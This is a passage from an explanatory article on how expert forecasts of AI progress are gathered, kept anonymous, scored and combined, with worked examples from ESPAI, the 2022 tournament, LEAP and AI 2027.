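In Cooke's method, usually called structured expert judgement, each expert answers test questions as well as the questions of interest. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high number, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

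If she judges her own uncertainty well, then out of 20 true values about one should fall below her low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high ones, and one above the high number. The organiser measures how far her results depart from this pattern with

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, *p* is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four ranges. The organiser then works out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's accuracy score.

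An expert whose 20 results fell 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four ranges would score about 0.62. One whose results fell 5, 5, 6 and 4 would score about 0.0009, because nine of the true values fell in the two outer ranges, where only two were expected.

An expert could score well for accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of her two scores, and it is zero if her accuracy score falls below a cutoff. Suppose the overconfident expert has an information score of 2.0 and the other expert has one of 1.2. Without a cutoff, their weights would be about 0.002 and 0.74, so the overconfident expert would have less than 1% of the influence on the result.

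Cooke's rule on names follows from this scoring. The organiser publishes the experts' names and affiliations, and separately publishes their individual assessments without attributing them. The organiser keeps a record of who gave which assessment so that qualified reviewers can check it. An expert with a score as low as 0.0009 has reason to prefer this to a named table of results. As in other confidential surveys, the protection is weaker when the panel is small.

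Cooke and his colleagues have tested the method by using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. In their results, performance-based weights have generally done better than equal weights, though critics have questioned how large the gain is. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI. An organiser could ask for next year's benchmark scores, but an expert who predicts these well may be no better than others at predicting when machines will be able to do every job.

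### The IDEA protocol: discussion under code names

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with open discussion. Each expert first researches the question and answers alone, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value before a best guess. The facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under code names. The experts discuss the evidence and what the question means, then answer again in private. The facilitator averages these second answers.

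The experts usually know who is talking during the discussion, but the code names keep them from matching a speaker to an answer unless she reveals it. If only one code name has a date after 2060, an expert who argues that the milestone won't be reached before then has in effect identified herself. She can still change her answer in the second round without anyone noticing, as long as the facilitator assigns new code names or shows only the group result.

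IDEA's developers tested the method on geopolitical questions in a forecasting programme funded by US intelligence agencies, and reported that discussion improved the answers. These questions are more relevant to AI forecasting than the ones students answered about Jupiter. But experts who answer twice also have more time to think, so an improvement between rounds may not come from the discussion or the code names.

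### The 2022 tournament and LEAP

Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. They chose 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists, from hundreds of volunteers to take part alongside superforecasters. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their forecasts.

Unlike a Delphi panelist, who sees only a summary, a member of the tournament could follow a particular teammate's forecasts and arguments. A username can hide who that teammate is, but others can still notice when he backs down. The public cannot link forecasts to individual participants in this way because the published results cover groups. After months of argument, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI, which suggests that the exchange did not simply push everyone towards the majority.

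The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, involves much less contact. Murphy and colleagues send the experts five or six questions about once a month. The experts answer online, usually give written reasons, and can edit a forecast for only a short time. When the organisers publish the results, panelists can compare their forecasts with others', and they will be able to compare their accuracy as questions resolve.

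Panelists also have some idea who else may have taken part, because the organisers asked respondents to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. These suggestions helped produce 172 further invitations. The public can see which organisations many panelists work for and that 12 of them had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI.

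When LEAP repeats a question, it is a little like a very slow Delphi survey. The Forecasting Research Institute first did this in the eighth wave, when it asked again about AI's impact by 2040. By then the panelists could have read the group's earlier answers, but they had also seen nearly a year of AI progress. Their slightly higher ratings the second time therefore don't show that they influenced one another.

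The organisers found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to AI risk, compared with 14% of the people they had set out to study. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. Because Murphy and colleagues could match answers to people, they were able to give less weight to respondents with ties to effective altruism and more to laboratory staff.

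LEAP's payments could bring back some of the distortions that hiding names is meant to remove. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the best forecasters can encourage more extreme forecasts, as in the contest model described earlier. They also plan to try scoring some forecasts against other panelists' forecasts when the truth is unavailable. Such a score can in theory reward honesty, but a panelist who misunderstands it may submit what she expects her colleagues to say.

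### Who sees what

The table shows what each arrangement normally lets people see. Organisers can depart from these rules, and many Delphi studies do.

| Arrangement | Organiser | Fellow panelists | Reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Names linked to answers | Summary and sometimes reasons, without names | No standard rule | Group result |
| Cooke's method | Names linked to answers | Often who takes part, but not who gave which answer | Names linked to answers, in confidence | List of names and, separately, unnamed answers |
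| IDEA protocol | Names linked to answers | Who takes part in the discussion; answers under code names | No standard rule | Group result; any individual answers under code names |
| 2022 tournament | Forecasts linked to participants | Teammates' forecasts and arguments | No separate rule | Group results; summaries of arguments |
| LEAP | Names linked to answers | Group results; how their own forecasts compare | No separate rule | Group results; many panelists' employers |

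In every case, an expert who fears her employer must trust the organiser to keep secret which answers are hers. Under Cooke's method, she must also trust the reviewers, but they can check that the experts are real and that the calculations use the experts' actual answers.

### Does hiding names remove responsibility?

Critics of Delphi have long objected that people can be careless with forecasts they don't have to defend. In a section of *Delphi Critique* on anonymity and accountability, Sackman (1975) argued that hiding names frees both the panelists and the people who run the study from answering for what they produce.

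The usual defence of anonymity is that an expert can be accountable to the organiser without being known to anyone else. *The Delphi method*, a section of OTexts' forecasting textbook, states that all the experts are held accountable while remaining anonymous throughout. The RAND Forecasting Initiative hides participants' names behind usernames but scores their accuracy and asks for their reasons. LEAP's organisers pay experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, offer prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons, and exclude people who both rush through the surveys and write almost nothing. They excluded only two experts (0.5%) from the first three waves for this, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so hiding names has not led to obvious carelessness. However, experts who agreed to paid monthly surveys may be unusually conscientious.

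This reply is strongest for questions that resolve soon. If an expert forecasts AGI in 2050, an organiser can for now hold them to account only for their reasoning. Prizes for written reasons provide this accountability to some extent, though LEAP keeps its criteria secret to stop people from gaming them.

Scoring also does not reveal conflicts of interest to outsiders. If a laboratory employee argues for an early date, other panelists and the public may want to consider what her employer stands to gain. An organiser can publish separate results for laboratory staff and academics, as long as each group is large enough to keep its members anonymous. In a Delphi panel of the recommended five to 20 people, one or two laboratory employees would be easy to identify, so the organiser may have to choose between keeping them anonymous and showing readers which forecasts came from laboratory staff.

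## How AI forecasts have turned out

Results so far favour neither named nor anonymous forecasts of AI. Anonymous panels have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while named forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. The two groups have rarely forecast the same thing at the same time.

### How a probability is scored

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

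Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments up to the end of 2025. One set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median probabilities were 65% for the models' autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar threats. All three ratings went up, so the scores are:

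- autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12
- cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- chemical and biological threats: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by answering 50% each time. The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% in two of three cases, but the miss raised the average by more than the other two lowered it.

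The Brier score rewards people for stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse 0.25 if she says 90% to sound more confident.

One result is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and Anna forecasts 30% while Ben forecasts 70%. Ben will get the better score 30% of the time. Over 11 independent questions of this kind, his chance of beating her overall falls to about 8%. But questions about AI are seldom independent, because one new system can settle several of them at once.

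A single date is harder to score than a probability. If someone predicts 2030 and the milestone arrives in 2033, we can't tell whether they thought 2033 was nearly as likely or almost impossible.

### Tasks in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The researchers who answered ESPAI in 2016 at first seemed to have forecast well. Levermore (2023) checked their median answers for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. They had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by early 2023, and he judged that it had managed ten. Their Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted timelines by 1.5 would have made the score worse.

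The panel could have matched its score of 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance, since ten of the 32 tasks were achieved. Choosing 31% would have required hindsight, but the comparison suggests that the panel was better at judging the overall pace than at judging which tasks would come first.

The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates from both surveys with his and other judges' estimates of when AI achieved each task.

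| Task | Achieved | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
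| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

AI did all nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and it had already done the first three when they answered. But Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. No task could have been late by 2023, so we can't infer anything from all the misses being early.

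The size of the misses is better evidence. AI achieved eight of the nine tasks before the date by which respondents gave it even a 10% chance of doing so. If the respondents had judged their uncertainty well, we would expect that for at most about three of the 32 tasks. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, accounts for five of the eight or nine surprises, so those five are closer to one large error than to separate ones.

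Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same number of years as before, and not at all if they had given the same dates. If he is right, respondents still have some wish to sound sensible even when their names are not published.

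A commenter in the online discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* concluded from the 2022 answers that the 2016 panel had only been lucky. Luck may well have played a part, though the panel's dates for the poker and essay milestones were exactly right.

The 2023 respondents expected AI to achieve the same 32 tasks one year earlier, on average, than the 2022 respondents had. Grace and colleagues again included every old task, whether or not AI could already do it. Their method fits curves that start at the survey date, so the combined forecast can be very soon but never in the past, which made it too late for any task AI had already achieved. The respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of achieving some new tasks by 2028, including building a payment website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without help. If we grade these forecasts before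 2028, we will again be able to count only the tasks achieved early.

Graders also disagree about which tasks AI has achieved. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet write an essay worth high marks, whereas Alexander counted that task as achieved the same year. Alexander's two lists differ on whether AI had matched people at transcribing speech. The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders often can't tell whether a laboratory could.

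### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced clearer results because its questions named particular tests. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI results that came true. Three were results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

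| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

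However, progress was fast on all four of these questions, which favours whoever expected more of it. Across all the resolved questions, the experts (on their own subjects) and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts had also expected more than the superforecasters from climate technology, where progress was disappointing. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

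Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than predicting no change or extending the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

Experts in the tournament gave AI progress two or three times the probability that superforecasters did. Naming cannot explain this gap, because the tournament published results by group. A gap of this size between named and unnamed forecasters could also have causes other than naming.

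### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's most closely watched forecast for 2026 concerns the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives each system software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that would take such a person three hours, though the system may work much faster.

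On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey that asked what the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

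The experts expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, but it doubled in under three weeks. Their forecast could still turn out right, but only if the best system's horizon at the end of December is no more than about 18 minutes longer than the best system's in May. The public's median forecast was already too low.

The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The Mythos result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours.

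### AI 2027 and the group forecasts

The best-documented named forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people during 2027. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They chose to be specific even though each added detail made the whole scenario less likely to come true.

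In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. Weighting the 15 predictions equally would have given an average of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power and the authors did not want these to dominate.

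Some of the scenario's quantities also appear in group forecasts, which allows a rough comparison.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Group median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 74.5% in mid-2025, 80.9% at year-end |
| Annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | OpenAI: $18 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together: $16 billion | OpenAI: about $20 billion; all three: $30.4 billion |
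| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | About three working weeks | 3.4 hours (LEAP) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

The first two group medians come from the survey of 421 people. Both the named authors and the group overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The authors' revenue forecast was close, while the group's was too low by almost half. But the group answered a few months earlier, and the organisers had given it an outdated starting figure for OpenAI.

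The two forecasts of the time horizon differ by a factor of about 35. On a ratio scale, LEAP's median will be closer if the best year-end figure is below about 20 hours; otherwise, the *AI 2027* figure will be closer. But the forecasts differ in timing and meaning. LEAP asked experts in spring 2026 what they expected, whereas *AI 2027*'s three weeks come from a model set a year earlier to match the speed of its scenario. By early 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate coding in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s, both later than in the scenario.

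In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI Futures Project grades its own forecasts, which has obvious risks, and admits an error that makes one result hard to interpret. Time horizons have kept pace with the model it intended to use, but have moved at only two-thirds of the speed shown in the graph it originally published, which contained the error. Its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also fell short of the forecast, mainly because it later decided that its starting figure had been too high. Readers raised other problems in the discussion of the paper. One pointed out that nobody can yet measure whether a model is "aligned", meaning that it has the goals its developers intended.

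The group's other forecasts were also mixed. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right on two difficult tests, one of machine-learning research and one of mathematics. The median was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and about three times too high on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's main problem. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate as those of the other half. A person's accuracy over one year is therefore of little use in judging whether to trust their date for HLMI.

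### Other named forecasts

Some named forecasts for 2025 came much too early. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades several of them:

- Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human. The verdict was "mostly false", with the reservation that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36.
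- Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. He defined it as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. This too was false.

McLau's forecast is the only one of the three that we can score, because he gave a probability. Although he was wrong, his score is better than either group's on the Olympiad question, since a confident "no" that turns out wrong can score worse than a mistaken "probably".

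Kokotajlo also published a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that named events and dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right but lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did in late 2022. The United States restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than he predicted. The wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected did not come. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, so he was not an independent judge.

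People who publicly expect slow progress have also been wrong, but their forecasts are often harder to grade. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that he was sceptical until the pandemic, when he saw evidence that generative AI was about to take off. He adds that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle that would have let him predict it. His account is useful evidence of how surprised a well-informed sceptic was, but general scepticism can't be scored without a date or probability.

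The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a more specific forecast during 2025. He predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The number and the deadline make this a fair test, provided that someone neutral decides what counts as solving a task. But the prediction is cautious. It would be correct whether the best system solved four tasks or none, so a correct prediction would not show that progress had been slow.

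### Why the records don't isolate naming

The named and unnamed forecasters in these records are different people. Most of ESPAI's researchers have probably never forecast anything in public. The survey for 2025 recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. *AI 2027* is the work of people who forecast for a living.

The forecasters also answered different questions over different periods. A researcher predicting in 2022 when AI would write good essays had a harder task than an author predicting OpenAI's revenue eight months ahead. Most of the dates company leaders have given for AGI are still in the future, so those forecasts cannot be compared with either.

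Rewards also differ. ESPAI pays people the same whatever they answer, and LEAP pays more for accuracy. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Commentators may gain more from an exciting forecast than from a correct one.

Finally, people remember famous forecasts selectively. If 64 commentators each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. That person may become known for foresight, while the others will be forgotten unless they were memorably wrong. Surveys can encourage this too. Epoch AI's article names two of the 421 respondents as forecasters with strong credentials, and they came third and 14th. An unnamed panel's record is not selective in this way, because its median is recorded whether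 it was right or wrong.

A fair comparison would randomly assign experts to the anonymous or named group, as described earlier, after all of them had agreed to be named if chosen. The organiser would ask both groups the same questions on the same day, for the same reward. Everyone would give probabilities, and a grader who did not know which group each forecast came from would apply rules fixed in advance. Every forecast would count, including those of people who later dropped out.

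A test of whether naming forecasters affects their accuracy would also need many questions. If naming changed the average Brier score by 0.02, and the gap between the named and anonymous groups typically varied by 0.1 from one question to the next, the organiser would need about 100 independent questions to distinguish the effect from chance. The tournament had 38 resolved questions after three years, and only some of them were about AI.

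## How to design a more reliable survey

Too few AI forecasts have resolved to show whether experts are more accurate when named or anonymous. For now, survey organisers have to rely on evidence about how each option affects what people say and who agrees to answer.

### Who may see the link between person and answer

Students who had cheated admitted it about three times as often when Ong and Weiss promised anonymity as when they promised only confidentiality. But full anonymity stops the organiser from checking who has answered, and it made students less careful in experiments by Lelkes and colleagues.

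A confidential survey is usually a reasonable compromise if few people can link names to answers. One person outside the research team can hold the list that matches names to code numbers, while the analysts see only codes and answers. The organiser can tell respondents who holds the list and when that person will destroy it. An employee of an AI company then has to trust one custodian instead of a whole team, which might include a former colleague. In the small trial with American veterans, there was no clear sign that people disclosed less when names were separated from answers in this way than when they were fully anonymous.

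Respondents also need to know what a promise of confidentiality covers. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI systems could ever feel or perceive anything. Before the questions began, respondents read how the organisers would keep their data confidential and how it might be shared. A survey about AI milestones should do the same and mention the groups respondents are likely to worry about, such as employers and funders.

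### Codes that allow scoring

The organiser can build up a record of each respondent's accuracy only if respondents keep the same code from one round to the next. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. At five questions a round, that would take about 20 rounds, even if every question resolves.

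Lasting codes also let researchers tell whether a panel's forecast moved because its members changed their minds or because its membership changed. However, as described earlier, a respondent who repeats an unusual answer in public may reveal which code is hers, and therefore all her other answers.

To prevent this, the organiser can keep the lasting codes private and publish each round with new random ones. Outside researchers who need to follow individuals across rounds could apply for the linked data and sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

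### Job details that identify someone

Even a large survey's tables can reveal individual answers. Dreksler and colleagues break down researchers' forecasts by how often they used generative AI. Only two researchers had never used it, and both gave 2075 as the year by which AI with subjective experience was 50% likely to exist. Anyone who knew that a colleague had taken part and had never used these tools would know her exact forecast. Few people would know both facts, and this forecast is unlikely to embarrass anyone, but a similar table of safety staff at one company could do more harm.

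Publishing only averages doesn't keep answers private in very small groups. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about AI systems with subjective experience, and only two of them worked in industry. If an organiser published the average answer for two such people, each could work out the other's answer from their own. Leaving out that average would not help if the organiser published one for all 67 experts and another for the remaining 65, because anyone could calculate the missing average from those two.

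An organiser could withhold results for any group of fewer than ten, though the exact threshold is a matter of judgement, and check that readers can't work out a smaller group's results from the other tables. Collecting only the details that the planned analysis needs is also safer. About a quarter of Caviola and Saad's participants did not disclose their location, so some experts may be wary of giving such details.

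### Whether to offer attribution

Some experts want credit for their forecasts, and readers may want to know who made them. But if experts can choose whether to be named, the named forecasts may be unrepresentative, as they were in Martin Ford's interviews, where only the experts who gave the earliest and latest of the 18 dates were named.

It is better to offer respondents attribution after they have submitted their forecasts and can no longer change them. The main source of bias is then who chooses to sign, which the organiser can measure by comparing the median forecasts of those who signed and those who didn't. The headline result should include both groups.

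Publishing named answers can also expose the people who decline to be named. If 17 of Ford's 18 respondents had put their names to their dates and he had still published the average, anyone could have calculated the last person's date. With a small panel, it may be safer to publish no names.

### Paying for truthful answers

LEAP links part of its experts' pay to accuracy, but nobody can score a forecast for 2045 in time to influence the person who makes it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honesty without knowing the right answer. Each respondent chooses one of several answers and also estimates what percentage of respondents will choose each one. An answer then earns this score:

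ln(actual share who chose it / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the *n* predictions multiplied together. Answers that are more common than the group predicted score above zero, and the organiser pays people according to their scores.

Suppose a survey asks whether HLMI is more likely than not to arrive by 2045. Researchers who think so predict that 40% of respondents will say yes, while those who disagree predict 25%. The method depends on this difference. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. It cites a 1977 experiment in which students willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign expected more of their fellow students to be willing than unwilling students did.

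If each side knows what the other will predict, respondents can expect these scores:

| What the researcher believes | Expected share saying yes | Score for saying yes | Score for saying no |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI is more likely than not by 2045 | 40% | +0.28 | −0.13 |
| It is not | 25% | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Both researchers do best by answering truthfully, even though the first expects to be in the minority. If the organiser paid people for agreeing with the majority, the first researcher would have a reason to answer no.

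Weaver and Prelec tested the method on 133 people, who said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The highest-scoring third of one group would earn $25 each, as would a random third of the control group. Some people in each group were also paid 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. The scored group claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when they were paid for each claim. They also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire.

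Before starting, the scored participants read that telling the truth would raise their scores and that an MIT professor had created the method. They might have been honest because they trusted this description. But in a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by score without any explanation, and those people also claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone starts from the same expectations, people with the same opinion make the same predictions, and the sample is large. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. Honesty is also only one of several stable outcomes, because a respondent who expects others to answer dishonestly may have no reason to be honest.

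Forecasts add further problems. A researcher may have no settled opinion about 2045, whereas a participant knows whether she recognises a name. If most researchers sincerely hold the same mistaken view, the method will reward them for stating it. The payment may also be too small to matter to someone who thinks she could lose her job for answering candidly. The method is probably most useful in a confidential survey, where respondents risk little by being honest and mainly need a reason to think carefully.

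The organiser can use the same data to choose an answer for the group. The method, described in the blog post *Surprising Popularity*, is to choose the answer that more people gave than respondents had predicted. If 40% say yes in the example, where the average prediction is only 30%, the group's answer is yes even though most people said no. This helps when a well-informed minority knows that most people are wrong. With HLMI, nobody can yet tell whether such a minority is well informed or merely enthusiastic.

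### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which forecasters with strong records work in two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she comes. If she expects the others to study the question carefully, she has a good reason to do the same.

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group that was not accountable for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. In a second study, highly accurate forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. In *Improving Judgments of Existential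 Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range scenarios that nobody can score in the usual way.

Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They might say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three settle on one of these answers, none of them gains by being the only one to change.

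The problem disappears if all the respondents know that at least one of them will do the modelling, and that careful work will lead them all to the same number. The second condition fits AI poorly, because experts who have studied the same evidence for years still give very different dates.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups whose members share information freely. If each of the 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance of knowing about an unreleased AI model, all 50 will miss it 61% of the time, and an insider will usually earn more by ignoring it.

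Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so someone who expects HLMI in 2032 but thinks the other group will say 2045 earns most by saying 2045. The payment therefore encourages herding. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a group of proven forecasters to be biased, but most AI researchers have no record of accurate forecasting. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits panels of proven forecasters better than surveys of what researchers believe.

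### Asking what colleagues will say

An organiser can also ask respondents to guess their colleagues' answers, without basing the forecast on those guesses. Dreksler and colleagues found that AI researchers gave a median probability of 25% that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034. When asked to guess the researchers' median, they gave a median answer of 50%.

The table compares this with other guesses from the same survey and from Caviola and Saad's. All of them concern AI with subjective experience.

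| Group guessing its own median | Question | Actual median | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | Chance by 2034 | 25% | 50% (median guess) |
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 (median guess) |
| AI research and policy experts (Caviola and Saad) | Chance by 2040 | 50% | 32% (mean guess) |
| Philosophers and other academics (Caviola and Saad) | Chance by 2040 | 35% | 33% (mean guess) |
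| Professional forecasters (Caviola and Saad) | Chance by 2040 | 15% | 30% (mean guess) |

These guesses show that pressure to conform could make forecasts either earlier or later, depending on what people believe about their colleagues. A researcher in the first survey who wanted to fit in would have raised her 25% towards 50%, while an AI expert in the second who wanted the same would have lowered her 50% towards 32%.

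Researchers' guesses about their colleagues' answers may not reveal their own private opinions. Researchers who believed in 50% but wrote 25% to look sensible might have guessed that others would say 50%, but people also write 50% when they have no idea. The researchers' median guess about the general public was also 50%, as was the public's median guess about the researchers. Researchers who guessed a year instead of a probability got their colleagues' median exactly right. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the error in the probability guesses came from the question format or from what people believe about one another.

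Caviola and Saad based participants' pay partly on the accuracy of their guesses, but the AI experts' guesses were still off by 18 percentage points. One possible reason they give is that social or professional pressure keeps people from mentioning early dates, so colleagues underestimate how many people expect them. There were only 18 AI experts, and people who expect early dates may have been more willing to join.

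The first row also shows a danger of reciprocal scoring. If Dreksler and colleagues had reported respondents' guesses about other researchers' forecasts as the forecast itself, the headline probability for 2034 would have doubled. The question about other researchers is best asked after respondents give their own forecasts, so it can't influence them. The organiser can then publish both medians, which would at least correct researchers' mistaken impressions of one another.

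### Combining the answers

The way an organiser combines the answers can shift the headline date by decades. Suppose three experts give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each expert's probabilities follow a gamma curve of the shape shown in the first section. The table gives the combined forecast, both for these answers and for the case where the third expert says 1,000 years instead of 100.

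| Method | Third expert says 100 years | Third expert says 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three 50% dates | 43 | 343 |
| Median of the curves: 50% chance | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the curves: 50% chance | 22 | 24 |
| Median of the curves: 80% chance | 36 | 36 |
| Average of the curves: 80% chance | 83 | 820 |

A few enormous answers make the mean of the dates useless. In the 2023 ESPAI, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,300 years, while the median was 20 years. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each respondent's probability curve instead of the dates. One extreme respondent then has little effect on the 50% date but can greatly delay the 80% date. Extreme answers have little effect on the median at either point, so someone who exaggerates for effect is less able to distort it.

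Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data. He used medians, replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, and combined the questions about all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations, giving them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
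| All occupations, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

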